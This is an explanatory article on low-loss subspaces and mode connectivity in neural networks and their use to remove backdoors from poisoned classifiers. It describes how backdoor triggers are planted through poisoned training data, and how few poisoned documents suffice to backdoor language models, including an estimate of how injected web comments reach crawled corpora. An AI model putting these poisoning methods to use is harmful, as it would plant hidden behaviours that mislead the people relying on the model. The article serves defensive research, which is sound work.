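# Low-loss subspaces of neural networks and their use against poisoned training

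## Poisoned training, backdoors and the loss of a network

A low-loss subspace of a neural network is a connected set of weight settings, such as a line, a curve or a flat slice, that all let the network do its task well. Since 2020, researchers have used these subspaces to try to remove backdoors from trained networks without retraining them from scratch. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker can plant in a network by altering some of its training data.

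### Parameters, loss and barriers

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input (for a picture, the brightness of its pixels) passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters called weights, adds parameters called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces a probability for each possible label, and the most probable label is the answer.

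Even a small network has many parameters. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied backdoors in a handwritten-digit classifier with only four layers of weights, whose sizes work out to about 281,000 parameters. One complete setting of these parameters is a list of 281,000 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space of 281,000 dimensions, called parameter space. Every network of the same design is one point in this space, whether it works or not.

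A loss function measures how badly the network does on a set of examples at each point in parameter space. The usual one for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label, averaged over the examples. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training starts from a random point and moves the parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on a handful of examples.

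Two training runs end at different points in weight space, w₁ and w₂. The simplest way to explore the points between them is to mix the weights, w(t) = (1 − t)·w₁ + t·w₂, with t running from 0 to 1. Each value of t gives a complete network that one can evaluate.

The loss can rise along the straight line between two settings of the weights that both have zero loss. For example, a network with one input x and two neurons, whose output is max(0, u₁x) + max(0, u₂x), computes the absolute value of x perfectly with weights (1, −1), and also with weights (−1, 1), which swap the roles of the two neurons. If the loss is the average squared error at x = 1 and x = −1, it is zero for both settings. A quarter of the way along the line from the first setting to the second, the weights are (0.5, −0.5), the output is half of what it should be, and the loss is 0.25. Halfway along, both weights are zero,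 so the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 1.

That rise is called a loss barrier. Its height is commonly measured as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at the two ends, which is 1 here. A loss basin is a region of parameter space in which the straight line between any two points has no such barrier. Both toy networks are perfect and compute the same function, but they lie in different basins, and averaging their parameters gives a useless network. In larger networks, two settings with a barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a curve of low loss.

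### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Poisoned training is training on data that an attacker has partly altered or supplied, and the poisoning rate is the share of examples that the attacker has altered. Gu and colleagues used a simple method. They copied a random share of the digit images, put a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label of the attacker's choosing, and added them to the training set. Then they trained the network in the ordinary way. The corner pattern is the trigger, and the network's learned tendency to output the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears is the backdoor.

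The researchers tried the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, so a test on ordinary images would not reveal the attack. At most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. A similar method worked on traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a sticky note as the trigger. The network classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a real sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

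Later attackers made the trigger harder to notice. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a public benchmark that implements 20 attacks and 32 defences, sort the attacks by the kind of trigger and by whether the attacker controls only the data or the whole training process. Four of them turn up again and again in work on repair:

- The blended attack mixes a second image faintly into the entire picture.
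- The sample-specific attack (SSBA) gives each picture its own invisible pattern, so that there is no fixed patch to look for.
- The warping attack (WaNet) bends the picture slightly and adds nothing to it. Its attacker controls the training process too.
- The label-consistent attack leaves every label correct. The attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the chosen class, and spoils their subject so that the trigger becomes the easier thing to learn from. Someone checking labels by eye would find no mistake.

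### Three measures

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into ten classes and the attacker's chosen label is "aeroplane". The tester stamps the trigger on 1,000 test pictures drawn evenly from the other nine classes. The attack success rate is the share of these that the network labels "aeroplane", and a defender wants it low. The recovered accuracy (Wu and colleagues call it robust accuracy) is the share that still get their true label. No picture can count towards both shares, so they add up to at most 1. Clean accuracy is the share of test pictures without the trigger that the network labels correctly. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

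| Network | "Aeroplane" | True label | Another wrong label | Attack success rate | Recovered accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 970 | 25 | 5 | 97% | 2.5% | 93% |
| After repair A | 30 | 900 | 70 | 3% | 90% | 92% |
| After repair B | 0 | 111 | 889 | 0% | 11.1% | 92% |

Repair A did what the owner wanted. Repair B left a network that labels every triggered picture "frog". Its attack success rate is zero and its clean accuracy equals A's, but the only triggered pictures it classifies correctly are the 111 that really show frogs. The trigger still controls the output, though the attacker can no longer choose the label. That may matter little to someone who puts stickers on stop signs to cause accidents.

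Some summary scores do not reflect this. The defence effectiveness rate, which Wu and colleagues report, takes the fall in attack success, subtracts the fall in clean accuracy, adds 1 and halves the result. It gives repair A 0.965 and repair B 0.98, so the useless repair scores higher. Their newer score replaces the fall in attack success with the gain in recovered accuracy, and gives A 0.93 and B 0.54. The numbers for A and B are invented, but the problem also appears in the benchmark's results, where the sum of attack success and recovered accuracy falls further short of 1 as the number of classes grows, from ten in the easiest dataset to 200 in the hardest.

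### The standard repairs

Purification means changing a trained model's weights to remove a backdoor. The defender typically has the weights and a small set of trusted examples, called clean data, but does not have the original training set or know the trigger. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared the usual methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives attack success rates for each method against two attacks, then the averages over all ten attacks tested.

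| Repair | What it does | Blended | Warping | Average attack success | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.7% | 98.9% | 95.7% | 91.2% |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on the clean data | 82.2% | 1.3% | 38.8% | 91.8% |
| Pruning (fine-pruning) | Removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, then fine-tunes | 8.3% | 0.7% | 21.7% | 92.1% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Disturbs the neurons in the most damaging way and switches off those that react most | 57.4% | 1.5% | 30.1% | 90.8% |
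| Trigger reconstruction (Neural Cleanse) | Searches for a possible trigger, then retrains the network to label pictures carrying it correctly | 84.3% | 98.9% | 63.4% | 87.9% |
| Unlearning (I-BAU) | Searches for the input change that misleads the network most, then trains that reaction away | 6.0% | 0.9% | 5.7% | 88.2% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | At each step finds the worst nearby weight setting and corrects the weights by the gradient there | 4.9% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 92.1% |

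Plain fine-tuning nearly erases the warping attack but has little effect on the blended one. To see why, Zhu and colleagues examined the network after fine-tuning against the blended attack. The size of the weights in the last convolutional layer had hardly changed, and the gradients were tiny, and no larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor than for the rest. They suggest that the network already fitted the clean data, so further training on such data had almost nothing to correct. Their own method, sharpness-aware fine-tuning, gets around this by deliberately pushing the weights away from their current values, with larger pushes for larger weights.

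Backdoor defences that score well on CIFAR-10 often fail on larger datasets. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 73% of the defences had been tested only on CIFAR-10 or on simpler images of handwritten digits. They then reran more than a dozen defences. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, almost all of them either left the backdoor working or ruined clean accuracy. Only Metasift held up on all the network types they tried, and it works before training rather than repairing a trained network. They kept every method at its default settings, which probably understates what some of them can do. Even when a repair lowers the attack success rate, the rate may rise again during later training.

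### Why poisoning is a live concern

Gu and colleagues reported success with poisoned images making up 10% of the training set. Language models train on billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so poisoning even a small fixed percentage of the text would take an implausible amount of writing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the size of the training set does not protect a model, because an attack needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the set is. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

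Training on 250 poisoned documents produced the backdoor in models of every size, but training on 100 did not. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In fine-tuning too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and measure, though. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, wrote that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives realistic post-training, the later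 stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

Two papers bear on that gap, and they found opposite effects of model size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, a far higher rate. The backdoor survived clean post-training, and its success rose as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a general bias with no trigger, and larger models kept less of it. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. The results may differ because later training can correct a bias that shows on ordinary inputs, while a backdoor doesn't show on clean data, but neither paper tests this explanation.

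Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily planted text reaches a training set. About 3.4% of crawled web pages had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments the researchers inserted in simulation, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of crawled documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one large public training set.

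### Many settings for one task

Many weight settings do the ordinary task about equally well, and only some of them carry the backdoor. For example, suppose the toy network has a second input s, which is 0 on ordinary examples and 1 when the trigger is present, and a weight c that carries s straight to the output. The network then computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) + c·s. The clean loss is zero for every value of c, because s is 0 on ordinary data, so varying c traces a straight line through parameter space with no loss barrier. On triggered inputs, the output is wrong by c.

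Suppose poisoned training has left c at 5. Fine-tuning on clean data will leave it there because the gradient with respect to c is zero. Moving along the line to c = 0 would remove the backdoor without reducing accuracy, but a defender can't tell from the clean data that c = 0 is the place to stop.

Real networks are messier than the toy example. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit classifier that seemed to respond only to the trigger, but in the traffic-sign network they found only groups of neurons in a later layer that fired when the sticker was present. Still, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, found something much like the toy line when they joined two backdoored image classifiers by a curve trained on a small amount of clean data. Networks close to either end of the curve had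 clean accuracy similar to that of the original classifiers, but the attack success rate had fallen from near 100% to near zero.

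## How low-loss subspaces are found

Besides curves like the one Zhao and colleagues trained, researchers build straight lines, triangles, higher-dimensional versions of triangles, and flat slices of parameter space in which a network can be trained from the start. Some methods begin with two trained networks, some with one, and some with none.

### Curves between two trained networks

Separately trained networks can be connected by paths of low loss, even though the straight line between them usually crosses a high loss barrier. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, and Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently built such paths between image classifiers that had started from different random weights. This is called mode connectivity, where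 a mode is a well-trained weight setting.

Garipov and colleagues keep the two trained networks, w₁ and w₂, fixed as endpoints. They add one more point in parameter space, the control point c, which bends the path. The simplest path is a polygonal chain, with one straight segment from w₁ to c and another from c to w₂. A smoother choice is the quadratic Bezier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²·w₁ + 2t(1 − t)·c + t²·w₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

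The three multipliers add to 1. At t = 0 the formula gives w₁, at t = 1 it gives w₂, and halfway along it gives a mixture of one quarter w₁, one half c and one quarter w₂. The curve therefore bends towards c but does not normally touch it.

Training changes only c. Each step picks a random t between 0 and 1, builds the network φ(t), and computes its loss and gradient on a small batch of examples, as in ordinary training. It then multiplies the gradient by 2t(1 − t), the coefficient of c in φ(t), and uses the result to update c. Over many steps, this lowers the expected loss at a random t. Garipov and colleagues measured both this and the average loss along the length of the curve and found them very close, though they can differ because equal steps in t can cover unequal distances.

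The two-parameter loss (x² + y² − 1)² illustrates the method. It is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin and positive everywhere else, so the low-loss region is a ring. The straight line between the endpoints (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has its midpoint at the origin, where the loss is 1. A quadratic Bézier curve between the same endpoints, with its control point at (0, 2), has its midpoint at (0, 1), where the loss is 0. At t = 0.25 the curve passes through (0.5, 0.75), where the loss is about 0.035. The highest loss on the curve is 0.0625.

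Training can find such a control point. Suppose c starts at (0, 1) and the first random t is 0.5. The network at that point on the curve is (0, 0.5), with loss 0.5625 and gradient (0, −1.5). Since c has weight one half there, the gradient for c is (0, −0.75), and a step of size 0.5 moves c to (0, 1.375). The loss at the curve's midpoint falls to 0.28. The expected loss is lowest, at 0.019, when c is near (0, 2.12). The loss at c itself is about 12, but this does no harm because c only shapes the curve and no one uses it as a network.

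Garipov and colleagues compared the worst test error along each kind of path for real classifiers. VGG-16 and the ResNets are standard image classifier designs, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Network and data | Worse endpoint | Straight line | Chain with one bend | Bezier curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.01% | 90% | 7.28% | 7.01% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.74% | 80% | 7.35% | 6.24% |
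| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.56% | 66.6% | 10.38% | 4.83% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.94% | 99.01% | 30.92% | 31.23% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.83% | 26.12% | 26.1% |

An error of 90% on ten classes is no better than guessing. Error along the curves stays within about two percentage points of the error at the endpoints, while the chain has one stretch of high error on the Wide ResNet. The same approach worked less well on a small language model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was at most 78.9 at the endpoints, 615.7 on the straight line and 84.0 on the curve.

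For a defender it matters whether the networks along a path behave differently, since a path of networks that all behave alike would carry a backdoor from one end to the other. Some paths don't change the predictions. In certain networks one can shrink all the weights towards zero in the right proportions and keep every predicted label, although the loss rises a lot. Networks along the trained curves do behave differently. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along the curve, and the test error was as low as when they averaged both endpoints. Averaging helps only when the networks make different mistakes. The paths are also not unique. Two training runs between the same VGG-16 endpoints, which were 50 apart, produced chains whose bends were 29.6 apart.

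Draxler and colleagues used the nudged elastic band, a method from molecular physics for finding the easiest route between two stable states. It works as follows:

1. Place a few points at equal distances on the straight line between the two networks.
2. Compute the loss gradient at each point and discard the part that runs along the path, so that the points do not all slide down towards the endpoints.
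3. Move each point by what remains of the gradient, then space the points evenly again.
4. After some rounds, insert new points wherever the loss between two neighbours rises well above what their own losses would suggest, and repeat.

The highest loss on the finished path was often several times the loss at the endpoints, but both were small. For a 100-layer network on CIFAR-10, the training loss rose from 0.0005 to 0.0026 and the test error from 4.9% to 5.1%. These increases generally shrank as networks became wider and deeper. In a network with a single narrow convolutional layer, the error rose from 21.4% to 23.6%.

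Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare capacity makes the flat paths possible. For example, a toy network of two neurons can compute the absolute value of x with weights (1, −1) or (−1, 1), but there is a barrier between these two settings. Adding a third neuron with weight 0 turns them into (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The first can then be changed into the second in three gradual steps. The weight −1 moves from the second neuron to the third, giving (1, 0, −1), then the weight 1 moves from the first to the second, giving (0, 1, −1), and finally the −1 moves from the third to the first, giving (−1, 1, 0). The output stays correct throughout, so three straight segments join the two settings with zero loss.

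More recent work has found such paths beyond image classifiers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) presents evidence from generative models and from contrastive models, which learn by comparing examples with each other. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained to obey a physical equation have a high loss barrier on the straight line between them and none on a Bezier curve. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), researchers joined pairs of transformers (the network design used in language models) that had learned to add numbers modulo 97. Loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85% along the paths. The researchers conjecture that all weight settings with a loss below 0.0015 form a single connected region.

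This remains a conjecture. According to the survey *Model Merging* (2026), the early theoretical results apply in the regimes studied and are not a general theorem for deep networks. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) proves a result on loss barriers for networks with one hidden layer, but it does not show that a straight low-loss path exists or identify the reordering of neurons that might make one possible.

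### Lines and simplexes learned in one run

Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, showed that a whole line of low-loss networks can be trained from scratch, without first training two separate networks. The line's endpoints, ω₁ and ω₂, start as separate random settings. For each batch of examples, the method draws a mixing weight α between 0 and 1, builds the network (1 − α)·ω₁ + α·ω₂, and computes its loss and gradient. It then updates ω₁ with the gradient multiplied by 1 − α, and ω₂ with the gradient multiplied by α. If α = 0.3, ω₁ receives 70% of the gradient and ω₂ receives 30%. Over training, the whole line moves into a region of low loss.

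The method extends to a simplex, which generalises a line segment to more corners, as in a triangle or tetrahedron. Every network inside is a weighted average of the corners, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. To sample these averaging weights evenly, the researchers draw one random number per corner from an exponential distribution and divide each by the sum. They trained Bezier curves in the same way, updating the endpoints as well as the control point.

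Wortsman and colleagues add a penalty, β·cos²(ω₁, ω₂), to keep the corners apart, because a line that has shrunk almost to a point can also have low loss along its length. The cosine is the dot product of the two weight vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is zero when the vectors are at right angles, as those of separately trained networks nearly are. Rewarding distance would work less well because many networks contain normalisation layers that cancel out rescaling of the weights, so the corners could move apart without changing the networks' behaviour. With more than two corners, each training step applies the penalty to one random pair.

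The penalty pushed the endpoints much farther apart. On ImageNet, the endpoints of a line for a ResNet50 ended about 127 apart with β = 1 and 40 apart with β = 0 (no penalty). Two separately trained networks were about 173 apart. On CIFAR-10, the distance without the penalty was only 13. One of the defences against poisoned training does the opposite and pulls the endpoints together.

In most of the experiments, the network at the midpoint of a learned line was at least as accurate as one trained the ordinary way. The researchers think this is because ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of a flat region, whereas the midpoint lies inside it. When a ResNet50 was trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy along the line was slightly lower than with ordinary training, but it caught up with 200 epochs. Averaging the weights of two separately trained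 networks, by comparison, gives a network no better than an untrained one.

Wortsman and colleagues also built ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks instead of their weights. An ensemble of two networks from near opposite ends of a line came close to the accuracy of an ensemble of two separately trained networks, and sometimes matched or exceeded it. Drawing a separate α for each layer made the midpoint more accurate but the ensembles less accurate. Garipov and colleagues ensembled networks from a chain between two ResNet-164 networks on CIFAR-100. The ensemble of the two endpoints had an error of 22.0%, compared with 21.03% for 50 networks along the chain and 21.01% for three separately trained networks.

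Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) build a simplex one corner at a time in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*. They train each new corner in a short run while the older corners stay fixed. At each step, the training loss is the average loss of five networks sampled from the simplex, minus λ·log(V), where V is the simplex's volume and λ is a small constant. The volume term pushes the new corner outward, strongly when the simplex is nearly flat and more weakly as it grows. For a triangle with a fixed base and height h, the push is λ/h, so it is ten times as strong at a height of 0.1 as at 1.

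Benton and colleagues used this method to estimate how many dimensions the low-loss region has. Between two trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, they could add ten connecting corners before the volume collapsed, and all 25 networks they sampled from each simplex classified more than 98% of the training images correctly. The region thus has at least ten dimensions, though this bound depends on how well the search works. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks*, from 2019, had already fitted surfaces of a chosen dimension through several weight settings, but without the volume reward.

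Simplexes also make better ensembles. An ensemble of three separately trained VGG-16 networks had an error of about 6.2% on CIFAR-10, and extending each network to a triangle reduced this to about 5.7%. The second ensemble used 25 sampled networks, so it needs more computation per image.

### When a straight line is enough

Some pairs of trained networks can be connected by a straight low-loss path instead of a curve. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when two training runs end in the same basin. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order and with different random alterations, such as crops. They then tested 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two final networks. They counted the pair as linearly connected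 if the barrier, measured in error instead of loss, was under 2 percentage points.

Copies made at the start of training, from identical random weights, did not stay connected. The error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small one for handwritten digits, where it rose by less than a percentage point. Copies made slightly later stayed connected. On CIFAR-10, copies had to share about the first 1.5% of training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20. On ImageNet, they had to share 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50, measured by error on test images. Measured by error on training images, ResNet-50 needed a longer shared period, and copies of Inception-v3 did not stay connected at any of the points tested.

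Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which might explain the result by itself. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 copies for a full-length run after every split, early or late. The barriers were the same as before, so the state of the network at the split made the difference.

All points on the ring in the ring-shaped loss lie in one connected low-loss region, but the straight line between two of them cuts across the inside, where the loss is higher. The highest loss on the line rises as the points get farther apart, from about 0.0009 at 20 degrees to 0.25 at 90 degrees and 1 at 180 degrees. Whether two points count as linearly connected therefore depends on how much loss one tolerates, and the same holds for real networks.

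Fine-tuning two copies of one pretrained model resembles this experiment because the copies share all their early training. But the copies usually learn from different data, whereas Frankle and colleagues varied only the order of the data and its random alterations. They cite an earlier case in which Nagarajan and Kolter trained small networks from the same random start on separate halves of a digit dataset, and test error stayed constant along the straight line between the trained networks. This is weak evidence for larger networks, because small networks on digits are an easy case.

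Wortsman and colleagues took two networks that shared at least half of their training and mixed them using a separate random proportion for each weight, instead of one proportion for all weights. The resulting networks still matched ordinary accuracy. Networks on a straight line can also differ substantially in behaviour. The same researchers trained a line on ImageNet for 300 epochs and took two networks from just beyond its ends. Neither was better than an ordinarily trained network, but together they beat an ensemble of two separately trained ones. The barrier between separately trained networks therefore results from how they are usually trained, and diverse networks can exist without one.

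### Training inside a slice

All of the methods so far look for a set of good networks and then describe its shape. One can also fix a flat slice of parameter space in advance and see whether it contains a good network. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wrote the weights as

w = w₀ + Pz.

Here w₀ is the random starting point, a list of D numbers. P is a fixed table with D rows and d columns, and each column is a random direction of length 1. Training changes only z, a list of d numbers that starts at zero. If d is 2, every network that training can reach lies on one plane through w₀.

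The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which training in a random d-dimensional slice reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. In three-dimensional space, a plane and a line nearly always meet, while two lines nearly always miss. In general, a random flat slice of dimension d in D-dimensional space meets a flat set of dimension s when d + s is at least D. Suppose 1,000 numbers must satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. The solutions form a flat set of 990 dimensions, so the intrinsic dimension is 10. Training in random slices began to succeed at d = 10, as predicted.

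For real networks the numbers were small compared with the number of weights, except on the hardest dataset.

| Task and network | Number of weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Digits (MNIST), convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet, convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
| Digits with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |

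Across 20 fully connected digit classifiers, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Almost every weight added to a network therefore adds a dimension to the set of good weight settings. The last row of the table is relevant to poisoning because it shows that memorising arbitrary labels takes far more dimensions than learning the digits. But a backdoor is a single simple rule, so a network may well be able to learn it within a low-dimensional subspace.

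The 90% threshold also makes the result look better, since fully matching a well-tuned network can require nearly all the dimensions. The geometric argument is exact only when the solution set is flat. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) makes the idea more rigorous by generalising co-dimension, the number of dimensions that the solution set lacks.

Training can succeed in far fewer dimensions when the directions come from an earlier training run than when they are random. In *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained a small ResNet with 78,330 weights on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and saved the weights after each. They subtracted the average of the saved weights and ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the weights vary most. Five directions accounted for over 90% of the variation. They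 kept 15, went back to the original starting point, and trained again, moving only in those 15 directions. Test accuracy was 85.18%, against 83.84% for ordinary training of all the weights. Training in 7,982 random directions had reached only 58.35%.

The 15 directions came from an ordinary training run, so training inside the slice takes little compute only after that run is done. Training inside such slices also resists noise, still giving over 50% test accuracy when 90% of the training labels were replaced at random. Random errors pull the weights in no consistent direction, but poisoned examples all reinforce the same rule. If they were present in the first run, the saved settings may include the direction of the backdoor. Low-rank adapters, the small add-on matrices used to fine-tune language models, also restrict training to few dimensions.

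### Where gradient descent makes progress

The success of small slices fits an older suggestion, made in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), that learning may take place mostly within a small subspace. The paper based this on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Early in training, the gradient moved almost entirely into the space spanned by a few of these eigenvectors, about as many as there were classes, and that space changed only slowly.

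Later tests suggest the opposite. According to *BSFA* (2025), Song and colleagues found in 2024 that learning takes place in the bulk, meaning all directions except the sharpest few. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) trained a network normally, then continued training while discarding part of every step. When it kept only the part in the sharp directions, the training loss stopped falling. Keeping only the bulk part let training continue as before, although it often diverged at larger learning rates. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same pattern when several machines train copies of a network in parallel and periodically average them.

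A two-parameter example shows how the gradient can point mostly in one direction while progress happens in another. Suppose the loss is 50x² + 0.5y², starting at x = 0.1, y = 1. The gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies in the sharp direction x. With a learning rate of 0.02, x keeps jumping between 0.1 and −0.1, while y shrinks by 2% at every step, so all the lasting progress is in y. At any higher learning rate, x diverges. *BSFA* reports a similar result from scaling the sharp and bulk parts of the update separately. Changing the step size in the sharp directions hardly affected the speed of learning, while changing it in the bulk directions affected it markedly.

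This is consistent with the 15-dimensional slice. The sharp directions describe the loss around the current point and shift during training, whereas the slice contains the directions in which the weights moved over a whole run. A network can move far along a few directions that each make up little of the gradient at any moment. The choice of fixed slice still matters. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorted directions by what training does to a small change in the starting weights. Training worked in a slice of about 300 directions in which such changes shrink, and in one of about 1,000 in which they grow. In directions where the changes stay nearly the same, training failed until the slice had about 4,000 dimensions. (The study also calls these directions "the bulk", but in a different sense.) For physics-informed networks, *A Systematic Analysis of a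 Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) selects Hessian directions by how much of the gradient lies in each, rather than by how sharply the loss curves there.

### Cost, and inputs outside the training data

The methods differ widely in price, and the endpoints are often the most expensive part.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Further cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bezier curve or chain | Two trained networks | Epochs that usually take less than 50% longer than ordinary ones |
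| Nudged elastic band | Two trained networks | About one more full training run for each path |
| Learned line or simplex | Nothing | One training run, slightly slower, with one copy of the weights in memory per corner |
| Growing simplex | One trained network | On CIFAR-10, 10 epochs for each new corner, against 200 for the network |
| Straight line | Two networks with shared early training | Testing some points on the line |
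| Random slice | Nothing | One run for each size of slice tried, plus the work of handling the random directions |
| Slice from past training | One partial run, such as 30 epochs | A second run in a few dimensions |

Batch normalisation layers rescale their inputs using the inputs' average and spread over the training data, and the stored values are wrong for a network at a new point on a curve. Garipov and colleagues recompute them with an extra pass over the training data for each network they want to use. A defender who lacks the original data would have to estimate these values from the clean data.

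These methods lower the loss on the examples they use but don't guarantee low loss on other inputs. On ImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues found that networks on one learned line had similar accuracy on ordinary test images but different accuracy on images with artificial snow or altered contrast. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not show which networks would do better on the altered ones.

Pictures with a trigger are also a different kind of input from the clean training data. In the toy network, an extra weight carries the trigger signal straight to the output. If this trigger weight is 5 at both endpoints, it is also 5 at the control point, which Garipov and colleagues start at the centre of the straight line between them. Training on clean data never changes this weight, so every network on the finished curve has the backdoor at full strength, whatever its clean loss. If the control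 point had started with a trigger weight of 0, the curve's midpoint would have had a trigger weight of 2.5, a quarter of 5 from each endpoint, with the same clean loss. In this toy network, only something other than the clean loss, such as the starting position or a penalty on large weights, can weaken the backdoor.

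## Repairing a backdoored classifier along a low-loss curve

Someone who downloads a trained image classifier and has a few hundred trusted pictures cannot easily tell whether the classifier has a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues proposed a repair for this case. Using only the trusted pictures, the owner trains a Bezier curve from the suspect network to a second network, then replaces the suspect network with one from partway along the curve. Later papers call this mode connectivity repair. It worked in nearly all of the original tests and failed in most of the later ones. Differences in the trigger and the second network explain part of the gap.

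### The procedure

1. Take two networks of the same design, either or both of which may have a backdoor. An owner with only one network fine-tunes a copy of it on the clean data and uses the copy as the other endpoint.
2. Keep both endpoints fixed and train the control point of a Bezier curve between them on the clean data alone. Zhao and colleagues trained for 100 epochs.
3. Take the network a short way in from one end, such as t = 0.1 or t = 0.2.
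4. Measure its clean accuracy, and move closer to the end if the accuracy is too low.

These steps don't use the trigger, but networks along the curve can still lose the backdoor. Let the ring-shaped loss (x² + y² − 1)² be the clean loss, and let y² be the loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the network gives the attacker's label. Both losses are zero at the endpoints (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so both networks do the ordinary task and have a working backdoor. With the control point at (0, 2), the curve runs as follows.

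| t | Point | Clean loss | Trigger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.80, 0.36) | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | (0.60, 0.64) | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The backdoor works only near the horizontal axis. A curve that stayed there would cross the middle of the ring, where the clean loss is 1, so training on the clean loss bends the curve away from the axis and the trigger loss rises.

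The result is different if the endpoints are close together. Suppose fine-tuning has moved a copy of (1, 0) by 10 degrees around the ring, to about (0.98, 0.17), where the trigger loss is 0.03. The clean loss on the straight line between the two points never exceeds 0.0001, so training barely bends the line, and no network on it has a trigger loss above 0.03.

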